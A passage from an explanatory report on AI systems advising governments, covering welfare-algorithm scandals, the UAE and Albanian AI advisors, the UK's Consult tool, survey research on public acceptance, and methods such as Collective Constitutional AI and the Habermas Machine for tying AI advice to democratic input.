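Both systems had an administrative target, which was to recover money in Australia and to find incorrect or fraudulent claims in the Netherlands. Neither system used an estimate of people's wellbeing or followed public preference in any of the senses used here. Nobody had asked the people who would receive the letters about these targets, and Australian officials did not consult any outside group with an interest in welfare.

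A wellbeing estimate would at least have given officials a cost to compare with the savings. If the demands for money had lowered the life satisfaction of the 381,000 Australians who later received refunds by only 0.1 points for a year, the loss would have been 38,100 WELLBYs, worth about £495 million at the UK Treasury's 2019 price. The 0.1 figure is invented, and the real effect may have been much larger for people who went without food or spent years disputing a debt.

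However, the two cases don't prove that either kind of evidence would have prevented the harm. Many voters might have supported a crackdown. The Dutch inquiry found that members of parliament and journalists had pushed for tougher action against fraud, and the Australian commissioner called anti-welfare rhetoric "easy populism, useful for campaign purposes". A poll about benefit fraud in general could have encouraged both governments, because few respondents would have imagined being falsely accused themselves.

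An advisor that maximised wellbeing might also have supported a version of Robodebt, if the recovered money could have paid for programmes that produced more WELLBYs than the letters destroyed. The plainest objection, that the scheme was illegal, didn't depend on either ranking. To make it legal, the government would have had to ask parliament to rewrite the rules under which people had received benefits years earlier. The Royal Commission thought that such a change would certainly have met opposition from parliament and the public. Officials left averaging out of the proposal, and so avoided the stage at which the public was most likely to hear about it and object.

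### AI advisors in the United Arab Emirates and Albania

The Dutch and Australian systems helped to decide what individuals owed. The United Arab Emirates has gone further than most countries in giving an AI system a formal role in advising ministers. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would be an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026 and would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state-owned companies. It was meant to analyse decisions as ministers and board members made them, give technical advice and make policies more efficient.

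A policy can be efficient at producing growth, health or government revenue, so aiming for efficiency leaves open which of these to pursue. The announcement mentioned neither wellbeing nor what residents want. The omission of wellbeing is a little surprising, since the country appointed a minister of state for happiness in 2016 and could have told the system to use the country's wellbeing surveys. The announcement also didn't specify which model the system would run on, what data it would use or whether anyone outside the government would see its advice. Unless residents can see the advice, they can't tell whether a minister followed it or what it left out.

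In April 2025 the Emirati Cabinet approved a related project, a new office that would use AI to help draft and revise laws and to track their effects on the population and the economy. The system could include life satisfaction among the effects it tracks, but officials mainly promoted the project as a way to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%.

Albania's AI system Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on the government's website, where it helped people obtain official documents. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a minister responsible for public procurement, the awarding of state contracts to private companies. He said that it would make tenders completely free of corruption.

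If Diella chose the winning bids, it would be deciding rather than advising. But a presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the "virtual minister", so a person is still legally accountable for its work. Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional.

Diella's task is to apply procurement rules honestly, an aim many Albanians would no doubt welcome. Although neither wellbeing nor public preference has an obvious place in this task, someone still has to decide what counts as a good bid, for example how much extra the state should pay for a safer road or for jobs in a poor region. When Rama appointed Diella, the government did not explain who would set such criteria, which humans would check the results or how it would stop people from manipulating the system.

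The last of these omissions soon looked more serious. Albania's national information agency had developed Diella with help from Microsoft. In December 2025 a court placed the agency's director under house arrest while prosecutors investigated alleged tender-rigging at the agency. The allegations concerned the agency's own contracts, not Diella's work, but a system can't take corruption out of a process if the people who control the system are corrupt.

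### Sorting consultation replies in the UK

The UK government has a more modest tool that deals directly with expressed preference. Consult, part of a set of AI tools called Humphrey for civil servants, sorts written replies to public consultations. A language model reads the replies to a question and suggests a list of themes. Officials can correct the list, and the model then assigns each reply to one or more themes. The developers have published the code.

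The Scottish Government first used Consult on a live consultation in 2025, about how to regulate non-surgical cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. More than 2,000 people and organisations had replied. Officials also sorted the replies by hand, and the UK government reported that the results were nearly identical and that the differences hardly affected how common each theme appeared to be. In a later test, the tool sorted more than 50,000 replies to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking its work.

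The cost is only about half a penny per reply. But the experts' 22 hours comes to less than 1.6 seconds per reply, so they can't have read them all. They could have checked a sample, which would catch common errors more reliably than rare ones. If the model misfiled the one reply that pointed out a missing ramp, the ranking of themes would barely change and officials might never see that reply. Officials could reduce this risk by having the model list the replies that fit none of the themes well, and reading those themselves.

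Consult also can't correct for who replied, so its theme counts are no better as evidence of public opinion than the replies themselves. The figures on speed and accuracy don't show whether ministers paid more attention to what people wrote. In the OECD's 2025 survey, only 32% of people thought their government would be likely to adopt views expressed in a public consultation. Faster sorting might help if it gives officials time to respond properly, but it could also lower the cost of holding consultations that change nothing.

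### Advice or decisions

Most research on perceived legitimacy finds that people dislike the idea of AI making political decisions alone but object much less to AI advice. In an early experiment, *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) asked 572 people about three ways to divide the European Union's annual budget. Politicians could decide as they do now, an AI system could decide alone, or politicians could choose from options that an AI system suggested.

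The experiment measured the three sources of legitimacy that Scharpf and Schmidt distinguish. Participants considered the existing arrangement the most democratic, so it did best on input. They rated the mixed arrangement no differently from the existing one on the quality of the process and results. They tended to see an AI system that decided alone as illegitimate. Starke and Lünich had expected the mixed arrangement to do worse than politicians alone on process, because people can't easily see how an AI system reaches its suggestions. The lack of a difference is mildly encouraging for AI advisors, although 572 participants across three arrangements were too few to rule out a small one.

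That study took place before most people had used a chatbot, but more recent work has found similar attitudes. In three UK studies, reported in *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (2024), Haesevoets, Verschuere and colleagues found that participants wanted AI to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts, and preferred it to advise them rather than decide by itself. Participants thought AI could contribute more to good results than to participation or a fair process, and considered it more suitable for decisions with little ideological content. People would therefore accept an AI advisor more readily on the timing of traffic lights than on whether to fund therapy or a rebate.

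People may accept AI because it works well and still feel that they are losing control. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested this in *Artificial Intelligence in Government: Why People Feel They Lose Control* (2025) by giving people in the UK descriptions of AI in tax administration, welfare and law enforcement. Some descriptions stressed efficiency. Others stressed that when a task is handed to AI, people may not be able to understand the decisions, challenge them or take the task back once the government depends on the system. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust but lowered people's sense of control. Descriptions that stressed the risks sharply lowered both.

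Wuttke and his co-authors worry that early success could hide these problems until it is too late to reverse course. A survey experiment can't show that this happens, because it measures reactions to a description rather than to years of experience. But it gives reason to doubt a ministry that cites high satisfaction with a new AI system as evidence of public acceptance. People who have seen only the benefits may change their minds when they first try to appeal a decision.

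None of these studies compared an AI system that ranks policies by wellbeing with one that ranks them by public preference, so there is no direct evidence on which system people would prefer or see as more legitimate. A simple experiment could test this by giving all participants the same recommendation and varying only the reason for it.

### Whose acceptance

The OECD's survey asked people across its member countries, most of them rich democracies, how confident they were that government use of AI would achieve six things. These are the shares who were confident about each:

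| Expected result | Confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Humans keep the final say in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how government uses AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

People were more hopeful about results than about the process, which fits the findings of Haesevoets and her colleagues. Thirty-five percent were not confident about any of the six, while 22% were confident about at least five. Up to a quarter gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know, so many of these opinions may be weak. The question also covered government AI in general, so respondents could have been thinking of a tax chatbot, a police camera or a system like Robodebt.

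Averages hide large differences between groups. Among people under 30, 24% had no confidence in any of the six, compared with 41% of those aged 50 or over. The figures were 28% for people with the most education and 42% for those with the least. People who felt financially insecure or expected to face discrimination were also more sceptical than average. These groups include many of the people who depend most on public services and who suffered most in the Dutch and Australian scandals.

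Trust in government explains only part of this scepticism. People who trust their government tend to be more positive about its use of AI, but high-trust countries are not always more positive. In Norway, for example, more than 40% of people had no confidence in any of the six. The strongest predictor of optimism was a belief that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately. This is only a correlation, so it doesn't show that better regulation would make people more accepting.

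*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) looks more closely at the gap between people who depend on a service and everyone else. Its three studies had 3,249 participants in the US and the UK. In the first two, participants chose between a public servant and an AI program to handle welfare claims, using a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). The program was usually faster but wrongly rejected more people.

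The first study involved 987 Americans, about a fifth of whom were claiming benefits. The AI saved between one and six weeks of an eight-week wait, and made between 5% and 30% more wrongful rejections. On average, people would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. But claimants were less willing than non-claimants to use the AI in all 36 combinations of speed and error, by an average of 5.9 points on the scale.

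The UK study recruited 1,462 people, roughly half of whom claimed Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. Participants would accept an error rate five percentage points higher for each week saved, and claimants were again less willing than non-claimants to use the AI, by 5.7 points. Even when the AI was as fast and accurate as a public servant, participants slightly preferred the human. Telling them that claimants could appeal against a rejection made no clear difference. Appeals may still be necessary for other reasons, but a ministry shouldn't expect them to make people more willing to use the AI.

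A gap of six points on a 100-point scale matters, though it is not huge, because a national average mostly reflects the larger group. If a fifth of the population claims benefits and the gap is 5.9 points, the average will be only 1.2 points below the view of non-claimants but 4.7 points above that of claimants. An advisor that reported the average as "what people want" would therefore describe non-claimants quite accurately but misstate the view of those whose income depends on the system.

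Non-claimants were also poor at guessing what claimants wanted. Dong and colleagues asked some participants in each group to answer as if they belonged to the other, and paid those in the UK for accuracy. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness to use the AI by 4.2 points. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants were off by less than one point, an error that could easily be due to chance. Non-claimants who had claimed other benefits in the past, or who knew a claimant, did not guess noticeably better. Officials who design welfare systems are mostly non-claimants, so they may make the same mistake in good faith.

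In the third study, 800 Americans chose between two AI programs, with no human option. Large increases in wrongful rejections put off non-claimants more than claimants. Claimants may therefore object to AI as such more than to any particular error rate, perhaps because they expect to be treated with suspicion. If so, a more accurate program would not be enough to satisfy them.

A ministry can avoid much of this problem by reporting the views of the people most affected separately from the average, provided its sample includes enough of them. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people might include 200 claimants, which gives a margin of error of about seven points on any percentage for that group. Adding 300 more claimants would cut the margin to about 4.4 points. The ministry could also use the claimants' answers to check any model that predicts what they want.

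## Methods for tying AI advice to democratic processes

Even if a ministry surveys everyone a policy affects, its AI advisor may base its recommendation on someone else's idea of what is good. The differences between models in the social budget experiment were probably accidental, but a developer could deliberately build in its own priorities, for example by training a model to rank every policy by WELLBYs. Several research groups have looked for ways to give the public a say in the rules an AI system follows.

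### Principles that people with different views can accept

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at DeepMind, argues that developers shouldn't try to find the true moral theory and build it into their systems. He doubts that any existing theory is wholly right. Even a developer who had found the true theory, he adds, could not expect to convince everyone else by evidence and argument, because reasonable people disagree about how to live. Building that theory into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on people who reject it, which he considers a form of domination.

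Gabriel asks how people who disagree could fairly choose principles for AI. One possibility is what John Rawls called an *overlapping consensus*, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. For example, people may support human rights because they think life is sacred, because they see rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state, or because they think rights are a proven way to promote welfare. Gabriel also considers using the principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, and combining people's views by voting.

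An overlapping consensus may not cover the decisions a ministry has to make. Neither the therapy programme nor the rebate would violate anyone's right to be free from violence. A right to health care might favour therapy, but Gabriel notes that rights to goods and services have less support around the world than rights against harm. Published ethics codes for AI have a similar weakness. A review of 84 of them found that they converge on principles such as fairness and transparency but differ on what these mean. Companies wrote the largest share of the codes, and regions such as Africa and Central Asia had little part in them.

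Gabriel also warns that the way developers build a system can favour some values over others. In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns by trying to get the highest score. This resembles utilitarianism, the view that people should produce the most happiness. A WELLBY total would make a convenient score, but it is harder to train a system to respect a right that no total may override. A ministry could end up with an advisor that maximises wellbeing because that was the easiest kind to build.

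Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue in *A Matter of Principle?* that AI should follow whatever principles fair processes produce. This allows different principles for different settings, but much then depends on how the process works.

### Why not just follow people's preferences?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against training an advisor to satisfy as many preferences as possible, which would be a simpler way to avoid imposing a developer's values. People form preferences from their values and reasons, and a system that records only the preferences leaves out both. Adding up what people want for themselves can also miss what they think is right. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories but think it shouldn't do so.

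The method of adding up matters too. Developers often train models on many people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that this amounts to a *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives points for each place in a voter's ranking. In an example adapted from Revel and Pénigaud, seven residents rank three programmes:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
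|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Rebate | Therapy | Playgrounds |
| 2 | Therapy | Playgrounds | Rebate |
| 1 | Playgrounds | Therapy | Rebate |

Four of the seven put the rebate first, so it would win an ordinary vote. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one, therapy gets nine points, the rebate eight and playgrounds four. A model trained this way could recommend therapy to a town where most people preferred the rebate, even though nobody had decided that second choices should count.

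Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. They suggest, for example, that a good assistant should admit uncertainty about what a person values, recognise that some options are hard to compare, and help the person make an informed choice without trying to optimise their life. An AI policy advisor that followed these standards would explain the advantages of therapy and of the rebate to the minister, and would hesitate to say which is better.

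This suits an advisor that only supplies estimates. If the minister asks for a recommendation, the standards for the role must include a way to weigh wellbeing against preference. People with a stake in the decision are likely to disagree about that weighting, and may also disagree about who has a stake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave both matters to negotiation, so these matters also need a fair process.

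### What the developers' own rules require

For now, AI companies mostly write the rules themselves. *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its models, and the company uses it in training. Under this document, Claude should give balanced information on political subjects, use neutral terms, present several perspectives where people disagree, and generally keep its opinions on contested issues to itself. Claude should also refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request. The tests of legitimacy include whether people gain power by fair means such as elections, whether courts and the press can hold them to account, and whether they act openly. A minister who openly funded therapy against the result of a poll would pass these tests, unlike one who rigged an election.

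OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to not letting its models be used to manipulate people, undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. The rules listed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* include a ban on helping with targeted political manipulation and a default of taking an objective point of view. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice.

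Rules like these should discourage an advisor from campaigning for therapy, but they help much less with the recommendation itself. An advisor can be honest, neutral in tone and respectful of human agency and still have to rank one programme above the other. OpenAI's rules leave room for a ministry to decide how the advisor does this. The company sets the outer limits, developers who build on its models give instructions within those limits, and users give instructions within the limits developers set. A ministry that built its own advisor could therefore instruct it to use a weighting that the public had chosen.

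A ministry should also check which rules apply to the model it buys. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models and says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* objects that the constitution's rule against illegitimate concentrations of power does not apply to the models Anthropic supplies to the US military, where the rule might matter most.

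OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's investment in ways to collect public feedback on how its models behave, an effort it calls *collective alignment*. Anthropic has trained a model on rules that members of the public wrote.

### Turning points of agreement into policy clauses

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to write policy with the public on a large scale. Participants read about an issue, answer open questions on an online platform called Remesh, and vote on one another's answers. Nobody has time to read hundreds of answers, so a statistical model estimates how each participant would have voted on the ones they didn't see.

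The software then looks for answers that appeal to every demographic group, a method called *bridging-based ranking*. It ranks each answer by its support in the group that likes it least. For example, an answer supported by 62% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans ranks above one supported by 90% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans, even though the latter is more popular overall if the groups are the same size.

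GPT-4 turned the highest-ranked answers into draft clauses, and the organisers chose which ones to keep. Experts revised the draft, a second group of participants commented on it, and a third, larger group voted on the result.

Konya and colleagues ran the process three times with samples chosen to resemble the US population. Each run took about two weeks, recruited 1,500 to 1,600 people and cost between about $9,500 and $12,000. A citizens' assembly can take months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The resulting policies were guidelines for AI assistants:

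| Subject | Overall support | Lowest support in any demographic group |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 70% |
| Vaccines | 78% | 72% |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 75% |

The vaccine result is the most impressive because vaccines divide Americans politically. Under one of its clauses, the assistant should trust medical journals over drug companies when the two conflict.

But the final vote offered participants only one policy, so it doesn't show whether they would have preferred a different one. The organisers also had a great deal of influence, because they chose the questions, the background material, the experts and the clauses. Konya and colleagues recognise that biased or ignorant organisers could make the process less legitimate.

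They also acknowledge that the method doesn't directly handle issues where people disagree but someone still has to decide. A ministry that used it to choose between therapy and a rebate might get a popular clause about spending money carefully, but no guidance on which programme to fund.

### Letting the public write a model's rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI chatbot should follow. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Collective Constitutional AI*. Participants used Polis, a platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis sorted the participants into two groups with different patterns of opinion, and the researchers kept statements that had support in both groups.

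The researchers turned these statements into a list of principles and trained a model on it. They trained a second model in the same way on principles that Anthropic had written. The two lists shared about half their ideas, and the public's list emphasized objectivity and accessibility more. The models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in a test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and disability, but the two models had similar political leanings.

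The experiment showed that rules drawn from the public can change a model's behaviour without making it less capable. But Anthropic and its partner still chose whom to ask, removed unsuitable statements and rewrote the rest in a form usable for training. Anthropic also had no obligation to release the result. For a policy advisor, a more serious problem is that participants disagreed about whether AI should put the common good or individual liberty first. Statements on either side did not win support from both groups, so they were left off the list. A ministry choosing between wellbeing and preference would face a similar disagreement, and under this method the developer's default would probably settle it.

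### Group statements drafted by AI

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system at Google DeepMind that they named the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works with small groups, usually of about five people, in several steps:

1. Each member privately writes an opinion on a question.
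2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick the best ones.
4. Members rate these drafts and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system revises the statement in response, and the members choose between the new versions.

More than 5,700 people in the UK took part in the experiments. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and independent judges also thought the system's statements were clearer and fairer. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average, equivalent to four people in 100 changing sides if opinion had been evenly split. The revised statements gave noticeable weight to the minority's criticisms, so they did more than repeat the majority view.

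The third step relies on predicted preferences, but errors are less dangerous than in a simulated vote because real members can correct the result. The process may not count as deliberation, because members never speak to each other. Revel and Pénigaud point out that for Habermas, people deliberate by giving one another reasons and changing their attitudes as a result, and they argue that combining separate statements can't replace this. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, makes a similar complaint about most civic platforms that use AI, calling them an "engineers' democracy" that produces better surveys. The project he helps direct uses language models to support debate between people through translation, summaries and moderation.

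Reber adds that researchers know much better how to judge a translation than a summary of a political debate. A group of five can read the Habermas Machine's statement and object if it misrepresents them. A town of a million would need many such groups and some way of combining their statements, and few residents could check whether the final version was faithful. The system's original design also needed predictions tailored to each member, which Revel and Pénigaud consider impractical for very large numbers of people.

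### Representing a divided public

A single statement can hide disagreement. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish, Gölz and colleagues designed a process that produces several statements, each representing an equal share of the participants.

Suppose twelve residents say how they think the ministry should spend its money, and the process has to produce three statements that each represent four people. Eight residents want to help the worst-off, and the other four want every resident to get the same. If the process chose the three most popular statements, all three might be versions of "help the worst-off", and none would express the other four residents' view.

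The guarantee rules this out. It protects only groups large enough to deserve a statement, which here means at least four people. The list fails the test if every member of such a group would rate the same missing statement at or above some level, but rates their assigned statement below that level. For example, it fails if the four residents would all give "everyone should get the same" a 5 out of 6 and their assigned statements only a 2.

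To meet the guarantee, the process finds the statement that can win the strongest support from some group of four. It adds this statement to the list, sets aside the four people who like it most, and repeats the search with the rest. In the example, the first two rounds would probably produce statements for the eight residents who want to help the worst-off, and the third would produce one for the other four.

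A language model writes the possible statements and predicts how much each person would agree with them. Fish and colleagues proved that the guarantee holds if the model does both tasks perfectly. Real models don't, so the guarantee is only approximate. The researchers tried the process with a survey of Americans about how far chatbots should adapt to individual users. It produced five statements, and 93 out of 100 participants felt that these represented them "mostly" or "perfectly". The researchers divided people into batches of at most 20 because the model could read only a limited amount of text at once. Current models can read far more, but they still may not give each person's opinion equal attention.

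The drawback for a minister is that the process describes the public's disagreement without resolving it. That description may still be more useful to her than a bland consensus. From a list in which two out of three statements favour the worst-off, she could learn roughly how many people hold each view and why.

### A rule trained to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used AI to design a policy for a simple economic game. Four players started each round with some coins, and one player usually had more than the others. Each player decided how many coins to put into a shared fund, which then grew by 60%. The policy determined how much of the fund each player got back.

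To see how much the rule matters, suppose there are only two players. The richer one has ten coins and contributes five, and the poorer one has two coins and contributes both. The fund grows from 7 coins to 11.2. Three possible rules would divide it like this:

| Rule | Richer player gets | Poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
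| In proportion to the share of their own coins contributed | 3.7 | 7.5 |

The researchers first recorded how people played and voted under different rules, and trained virtual players to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust a rule until it won as many of the virtual players' votes as possible. Finally, new human players tried this rule and a rival and voted for the one they preferred. The AI's rule won a majority of votes against each standard rule. It was closest to the last rule in the table, but returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins.

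Players voted on a rule after living under it, so their preferences were better informed than most poll answers. But the AI's only aim was to win votes, which made it a pure delegate in the terms used earlier. If players had voted for a rule that made them less satisfied, it would have learned to offer that rule. With one rich player and three poorer ones, it could also win by treating the rich player unfairly.

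### Could the public choose the weight on wellbeing?

None of these projects asked people how much weight an advisor should give to measured wellbeing compared with public preference. The closest attempt to measure the public's view of how to use wellbeing data is Cooper and colleagues' experiment with gambles over imaginary lives, which was about how to share wellbeing between people.

A ministry that asks the public how to weigh wellbeing against preference would need a concrete question, because few people have an opinion about a numerical weight. It could ask how large a majority should be able to reject a programme that would produce three times as many WELLBYs as the alternative. It could then vary the size of the majority, the gap in wellbeing and the kind of people who benefit. Ideally it would ask before any decision was due, because someone who already knows she will get a £10 rebate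 has a reason to choose whichever weight protects it.

The methods would suit different parts of this task. Collective dialogues and public rule-writing could find conditions that nearly everyone accepts, perhaps that the advisor must always publish both rankings. They would probably leave out the weight itself, since they discard whatever divides people. The Habermas Machine could help a small group reach a compromise and explain it. Fish and colleagues' process could show a minister the main positions and how many people hold each one.

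Koster and colleagues' method is the only one of the five that adjusts a numerical rule directly. In principle, people could try several weights in a simulated town and vote on them. But although a game can pay players coins within minutes, it can't give them a year of better mental health, so they would have to imagine the gains in wellbeing. Their votes would then be subject to the errors people make when they predict their own satisfaction.

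Whichever method a ministry used, the public would be expressing a preference when it chose how much weight to give wellbeing. A strict defender of wellbeing could correctly object that this makes preference the final authority, but choosing the weight is different from choosing each policy. A town might vote to base most spending decisions on wellbeing estimates, just as a person who knows she is bad with money might ask her bank to limit her withdrawals. If the ministry then funded therapy against the wishes of 65% of residents, it could point to a rule that the residents had chosen.

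### Whether the losing side accepts the result

Even with such a rule, many residents would lose their £10. Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a decision as legitimate *losers' consent*. Suyash Fulay, who also led the experiment comparing delegates and trustees, has studied whether AI can increase it. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited 181 people in the United States, balanced among liberals, moderates and conservatives, and put all of them on the losing side.

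Participants voted on three proposals: raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, using race and gender in hiring decisions to combat inequality, and strongly favouring domestic over foreign job applicants. After each vote, they saw a decision that went against them. The researchers divided them at random into four groups:

| Group | AI interview | Display of other people's views | Participants |
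|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 42 |
| B | Yes | No | 48 |
| C | No | Yes | 44 |
| D | No | No | 47 |

An AI system interviewed people aloud for about 45 minutes about their lives, their work and their opinions on the three subjects. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then used the transcripts to predict each person's support for each proposal and pick out relevant experiences. Its predictions matched people's stated positions 82% of the time.

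The display showed the interviewed people as small figures, arranged by their predicted support and by how relevant their experiences were. Viewers had to open three profiles, one each from people with low, medium and high support, and could then open others. They could read interview extracts and listen to the original recordings. On average, they opened about four profiles and listened for six minutes.

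The next table shows, in standard deviations, how the display affected people who had not taken the interview. An effect of 0.7 would move an average participant above about three-quarters of the people who had not seen the display.

| Outcome | Effect | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Felt they had learned about the subjects | 0.93 | 0.63 to 1.23 |
| Understood how the decisions came about | 0.77 | 0.47 to 1.07 |
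| Trusted the decisions | 0.71 | 0.41 to 1.01 |
| Were willing to abide by the decisions | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| Felt heard | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.54 |
| Changed their support for the policies | 0.10 | −0.07 to 0.28 |

The display also led people to see others as more rational and more worthy of respect, but it didn't clearly make them more curious about other participants or more willing to talk to them. It had no clear effect on support for the policies, so people seem to have trusted the decisions more without agreeing with them more. Its effect on willingness to abide by the decisions, the measure closest to losers' consent, was much smaller than its effect on trust and narrowly missed statistical significance.

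The interview by itself made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but had little effect on most other outcomes. It also weakened the effect of the display, which raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations among people who had taken the interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and so reacted worse when they lost. A ministry that interviews residents about therapy and the rebate may raise their expectations of getting their way if it asks for their life stories.

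The researchers also interviewed 22 participants afterwards. Several wanted to know who had voted for what, and why a proposal had passed or failed. One complained that majority support was not in itself a reason, because it did not show whether the policy was good for business. Participants who had seen no display were more suspicious, and some wondered whether the other participants were real.

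Their suspicion was partly justified. No real vote had produced the decisions, and the researchers had selected the profiles so that average support matched the result they planned to announce. Supporters and opponents of a higher minimum wage each saw a crowd that mostly disagreed with them. This let the researchers study losers on both sides, but it also means that the display raised trust in results they had fixed in advance. A government could use the same tool to win acceptance for a decision that most people opposed. The experiment therefore measured perceived legitimacy, and a ministry would need outside checks on which profiles it showed.

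The study has other limits. The groups were small, with fewer than 50 people each, and participants had little reason to care about simulated decisions. The researchers could not tell which parts of the display mattered. People in groups B and D saw little more than the outcome and a brief explanation, so a simple table of votes with a few written reasons might have achieved much of the same effect.

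### Should the results guide officials or bind them?

Revel and Pénigaud want governments to use AI summaries of public opinion as a compass that shows possible directions but doesn't fix the route. They first present the strongest case for letting AI replace the vote instead. Majority voting, like AI summaries, is an imperfect way to find out what people want, and it captures none of their reasons. A system that could take account of everything people say might be more responsive.

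Part of their answer is that everyone can understand how a vote works. Each person has one ballot, and each ballot counts the same. A language model turns people's words into a result by a process they can't follow, so nobody can confirm that it treated them equally. People also can't give informed consent to rules they don't understand. A model can't answer for its choices as an elected official can. It can produce a plausible justification for almost any summary, but it has no principles to be held to and nothing to lose if it is wrong. If people came to believe that the system's account of what they wanted was more accurate than their own, it would be hard for anyone to challenge it.

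César Hidalgo, one of the researchers behind the Brazilian experiment on predicted votes, is more optimistic about delegating decisions. He has proposed that each citizen could have a software agent that learns their views and votes on laws for them. He argues that elected representatives have to speak for thousands of people on hundreds of issues, and that most citizens don't have time to study every bill. Letting people choose, inspect and overrule their agents would address some of the worry about control. But most people would probably stop checking their agents after a while, and the agents' predictions of their preferences would then determine which laws pass.

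Some theorists also object that deliberation needs real consequences, because people weigh arguments more carefully when their conclusion will lead to action, and because officials can easily ignore advice. In 2019 and 2020, 150 randomly chosen citizens took part in France's convention on climate policy. President Macron had promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", but the government weakened or dropped many of them. The members later rated how well the government had followed their proposals, giving it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

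A public dialogue can affect policy even if an AI summary of it doesn't decide the outcome. In 2017, a citizens' assembly in Ireland recommended changing the country's constitutional ban on abortion. The recommendation was not binding, but parliament put the issue to a referendum the following year, and 66% of voters chose to remove the ban. A proposal from an AI-assisted dialogue could be put on a ballot in the same way, and residents who distrusted the AI's summary could vote against the proposal.

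## Rules for weighing wellbeing against preference

If a town voted on how much wellbeing should count, its AI advisor would still need a rule for turning that vote into a recommendation. In the invented example, therapy has 3,200 WELLBYs and 35% support, and the rebate has 1,000 WELLBYs and 65% support. Five possible rules handle these figures differently:

| Rule | Recommendation | Origin |
|---|---|---|
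| Rank by wellbeing | Therapy | Economists' proposals for wellbeing policy |
| Rank by public support | Rebate | The delegate theory of representation |
| Rank by a weighted sum of the two | Depends on the weight and the scaling | Adapted from a published method |
| Let the public set the aim, and use wellbeing estimates to choose the means | Depends on the aim | A long-standing view in economics, and close to UK practice |
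| Report both rankings, explain the disagreement and recommend nothing | None | Constructed, though parts of it appear in the literature |

### Following a single ranking

Frijters and colleagues propose ranking policies by wellbeing, with officials funding whatever produces the most happiness per pound. Fewer people defend ranking by public support outright, but Hidalgo's voting agents and the game in which an AI designed a rule to win votes both come close to it. Both rules are easy to state and check.

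*Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) argues that neither choice nor happiness is an adequate measure of welfare on its own. Using choices to measure welfare assumes that people choose what is good for them, which is the thing in question, and happiness measures leave out things such as meaning.

A support ranking also depends on how the pollster asks. If support for the rebate fell from 65% to 48% when the pollster explained what therapy does, the recommendation would flip even though neither programme had changed.

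### Letting the public choose the aim

In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins argued that economists should supply facts and leave value judgements to politics. Fabian and colleagues trace much of modern policy analysis to this division. An advisor that followed it would ask the public, or its elected politicians, what public spending should achieve, then use wellbeing estimates to find the best way to achieve it.

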